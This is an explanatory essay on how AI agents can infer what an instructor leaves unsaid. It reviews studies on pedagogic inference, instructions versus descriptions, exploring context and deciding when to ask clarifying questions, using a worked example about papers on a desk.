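Their example is a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% belief that grass is allowed and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its estimate to 33%. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero,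 because a teacher would have taken the grass. An agent that assumes the instructor would have mentioned anything important treats silence about the papers the same way.

Milli and Dragan prove that the pairs always rank in the same order, provided that the person and the robot share the same goal:

1. Pedagogic robot with pedagogic person
2. Literal robot with pedagogic person
3. Literal robot with literal person
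4. Pedagogic robot with literal person

The proof takes three steps. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot makes the best possible response to a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, because a pedagogic person, by definition, does a literal robot no harm by teaching it. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot makes the best possible response to a literal person. So if the robot is going to be wrong about the person, it does at least as well by expecting no teaching as by expecting teaching.

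The desk example gives the same ranking once the mistakes have costs. Suppose that putting the papers in a drawer costs 10 if the instructor wanted them at hand, and that leaving them out costs 4 if the instructor didn't, because the desk still looks untidy. For now, the agent can't ask. If it assumes that the instructor thinks it is literal, it should put unmentioned papers away, and if it assumes that the instructor thinks it is capable, it should leave them. The average losses per request, counting requests that do mention the papers, are:

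| The agent's policy for unmentioned papers | Instructor thinks the agent is literal | Instructor thinks the agent is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Put them away | 0.5 | 4 |
| Leave them | 2 | 2 |

Putting the papers away is the better policy if the agent has read its instructor correctly, and much the worse one if it hasn't.

Milli and Dragan then tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment. Sixty people moved across a grid of colored tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colors was either safe or took away 2 points, which made eight possible sets of rules. In half of the instructions, participants were told only about their own points. In the others, they were told that another person would watch them, use the lesson on a different grid, and earn them a bonus. The robots had to work out from each participant's route which colors were safe.

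As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who *were* trying to teach, which the proof doesn't predict. (This second difference wasn't statistically significant.)

One reason is that people don't all teach as the model assumes. Only 70% of those in the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

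Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a blend of the two models, which predicted people's movements far better than either model alone, but the robot's conclusions about the rules did not improve. They show how this can happen with a small invented data set. One model makes the observed behavior four times as likely as another does, yet assigns a lower probability to the true goals (0.125 against 0.148), because it is worse at inferring the goal from the one action that people with different goals share.

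The people in the experiment gave demonstrations rather than instructions in words, and the teachers among them thought they were teaching a person. The proof also covers instructions in words, but we can't learn from the experiment how far real instructors depart from a model of how they write.

### Instructions and descriptions

A second study got a better result by having the listener infer what kind of help the instructor was trying to give. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's color and texture determined its value. The guide could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom," or a description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1."

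An instruction to pick a particular mushroom is ideal if the tourist will visit only the patch in front of them, but it doesn't help in a patch without that mushroom. A description may guide the current choice less decisively, but it remains useful later. Sumers and colleagues call the number of patches the horizon, and use it to measure how independently the listener will have to act. In the desk example, "leave the papers on the desk" is an instruction, while "I need those papers for the meeting" is a description, from which the agent can also work out what to do if the meeting moves to another room.

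The 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, who were going to visit one, two or four patches. They mostly gave instructions for one patch and descriptions for more. Sumers and colleagues then compared several simulated listeners by the average value of the mushrooms each would pick in future patches:

| How the listener interprets the guide | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the words at face value | 0.79 |
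| Assumes the guide is thinking of one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows the true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Infers the guide's horizon and the mushrooms' values together | 0.94 |

The last listener treats the type of message as a clue to how far ahead the guide was thinking. A description suggests that the guide was thinking ahead, while an instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of this patch, so the listener should infer little from it about other patches. This listener slightly outperformed even the one that knew the true horizon, apparently because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

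Compared with taking the words at face value, joint inference raised the average reward by 0.42 for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate, for example by calling a +1 feature +2 so that tourists would choose it, but people nearly always gave the true value. When an instructor explains what they want, the agent may therefore gain little by looking beyond the literal meaning.

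The horizon is separate from the agent's apparent competence. An instructor can expect an agent to work alone for a month and still think it is literal, as the professionals who wrote long briefs for an AI did. The method for competence would be the same. The agent would consider each belief the instructor might hold, ask how likely someone with that belief would be to say these words, and weigh the conclusions accordingly.

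### Looking around before asking

An agent can see some of what the instructor leaves out. If it looks at the laptop's screen, it can see the backup running, whatever the instructor thinks it can understand. Liu and colleagues analyzed 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions lacked requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project.

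Current models often fail to do this. Liu and colleagues built 64 programming and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening instruction stated at most two, and the agent could discover the others from files, records or trial runs. Eight frontier models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when the instruction stated all five requirements. With the partial instruction, their success rates on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Telling a model to treat the instruction as evidence rather than as a complete specification raised the share of requirements it met by 16 to 34 points.

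The problem also arises outside programming. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested agents on requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space," where the user presumably wants to keep active projects and any files that aren't backed up. The best of 16 models met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of 205 simulated scenarios. This success rate is lower than it would be for everyday requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

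Earlier conversations are another source of evidence. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that records each user's goals, preferences and habits. With vague instructions, the pair solved 63.4% of tasks, and the coding agent alone solved 51.9%. When past sessions with the same simulated user were available, the figures were 59.7% and 18.1%, though some of that gap may come simply from consulting the old sessions. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers fully or partly accepted 86% of the second agent's suggestions. The system models what users want and how they like to work, but not what they think the agent can do.

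### When asking beats acting

If the agent still can't tell whether the instructor cares about the papers, it can ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule. The agent compares how well it expects to do if it acts now with how well it expects to do after hearing each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. It should ask if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the question on the user.

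For the papers, let *p* be the chance that the instructor cares. Putting them away has an expected loss of 10*p*, and leaving them has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*). A question that gets a clear answer removes both losses but costs *c*, so the agent should ask when

> *c* < 10*p* and *c* < 4(1 − *p*)

If the penalty for asking a question is 1, asking is best when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.75. If the penalty is 2, the range narrows to 0.20–0.50. If it is 3, perhaps because the instructor is already greeting the visitor, the agent should never ask.

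| What the agent knows, besides the silence about the papers | *p* | Loss if put away | Loss if left | Best choice if asking costs 1 | Best choice if asking costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor thinks it is literal | 0.09 | 0.9 | 3.6 | Put away | Put away |
| Instructor spelled out an obvious step | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.4 | Ask | Put away |
| Nothing | 0.31 | 3.1 | 2.8 | Ask | Ask |
| Instructor spelled out no obvious step | 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.4 | Ask | Ask |
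| Instructor thinks it is capable | 0.44 | 4.4 | 2.2 | Ask | Ask |

When an agent decides whether to ask a question, the stakes matter as much as its uncertainty. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will ask too often about trivial things and too rarely about serious ones. Dong and colleagues proposed a rule that weighs both. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with two language models estimating the probabilities. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

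The agent can also state an assumption and proceed. Wen and colleagues distinguish this response to a vague request from asking a question and from showing no sign of noticing the problem, in their classification of an AI research tool's behavior. The agent could put the papers in the top drawer and tell the instructor where they are. If that reduces the loss from a wrong guess from 10 to 2, the expected loss at *p* = 0.31 is about 0.6, which is better than asking even when the loss from asking is 1. Stating an assumption doesn't help with the backup, because the instructor would hear about it too late.

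An agent also has to ask at the right time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and supplied it after the agent had done between 10% and 90% of the work. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing part of the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. Learning it at the 10% mark raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they achieved with full instructions. Learning it at the 30% mark gave 50%, and from 70% onward the information no longer helped. In a set of programming tasks, learning a missing constraint still helped at the 90% mark, with a success rate of 68%, compared with 56% without it. Some of these figures come from only a handful of tasks.

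An agent often has to begin work before it can see what is missing, so it can't ask everything at the start either. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, none of which could be filled by guessing or searching. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. For the desk, this suggests that the agent should look at everything first, which does no harm, and ask before moving anything that can't easily be put back.

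The agents in these studies had poor judgment about when to ask. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, four leading models succeeded 86% to 91% of the time with full information and 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. In the programming tasks, the best model succeeded 9% of the time. When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so about halfway through, when an answer about the goal helps little. Newer models have replaced all of these, but *AM-Bench* (October 2026) also found that agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear. It advises users to state, before handing over a task, which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval.

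Trinh and colleagues found that training can improve this judgment. They rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones, and it got better at both asking questions and finishing tasks.

### One more thing to get wrong

An obvious objection is that an agent that models the instructor's beliefs has one more thing to get wrong. Milli and Dragan's results support this, since the robot with the more elaborate model of people did no better even when people behaved roughly as it assumed. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) also supports it. In that study, people steered a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or gave chase, after being told which to expect. A program used their movements to identify which kind of robot they had in mind, and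 was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But using these beliefs didn't make the program significantly better at working out where people were trying to go.

The desk example shows how the extra model can do harm. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 2 and the instructor has spelled out an obvious step. The agent concludes that the instructor probably thinks it is literal, and puts the papers away without asking. If 0.8 and 0.1 are the right probabilities for spelling out a step, the agent does better than if it had asked, by an average of 0.5. If an instructor who thinks the agent is literal is really only 1.3 times as likely to spell out such a step as one who doesn't, the agent does worse by an average of 0.9 and would have been better off ignoring the clue.

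But an agent has to make some assumption about how often instructors mention what they care about. If it treats silence as proof that the instructor doesn't care, it assumes that they always mention it, and if it ignores silence, it assumes that they never do. At a minimum, it should know the actual rate. In the example, the rate averages 55% over both kinds of instructor, and this figure alone gives the same 0.31 as before. Modeling the instructor's beliefs about the agent helps only when the rest of the instruction gives a clue to them.

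How much a listener gains from reasoning about the speaker will depend on the setting. In Sumers and colleagues' experiment, even a listener with a fixed and often wrong assumption about the guide did better than one that took the words at face value. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) reports a much smaller benefit in simulations of a simple description game. Reasoning about the speaker raised a listener's accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% when the speaker was concise because they expected such reasoning. When the speaker assumed a simpler listener and said a little more, accuracy was about 85.5% with or without that reasoning. The speaker's few extra words improved accuracy more than the listener's reasoning did, which is another argument for asking.

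It seems reasonable, then, for an agent to rely on clues about the instructor's beliefs mainly where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to undo, such as choosing between the sink and the dishwasher. These clues are a poor reason to skip a question about something irreversible. The agent should also be more willing to use them as a reason for extra care than as a reason for less. If a request is terse, it should check the laptop before closing it, but it shouldn't assume that a long request includes everything important.

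An agent that works for the same person repeatedly can replace some of this guesswork with a record. If the instructor has cared about papers ten times before and mentioned them nine of those times, the agent can use that rate. The rate will go out of date, though, because an instructor who sees the agent handle the papers well may stop mentioning them.
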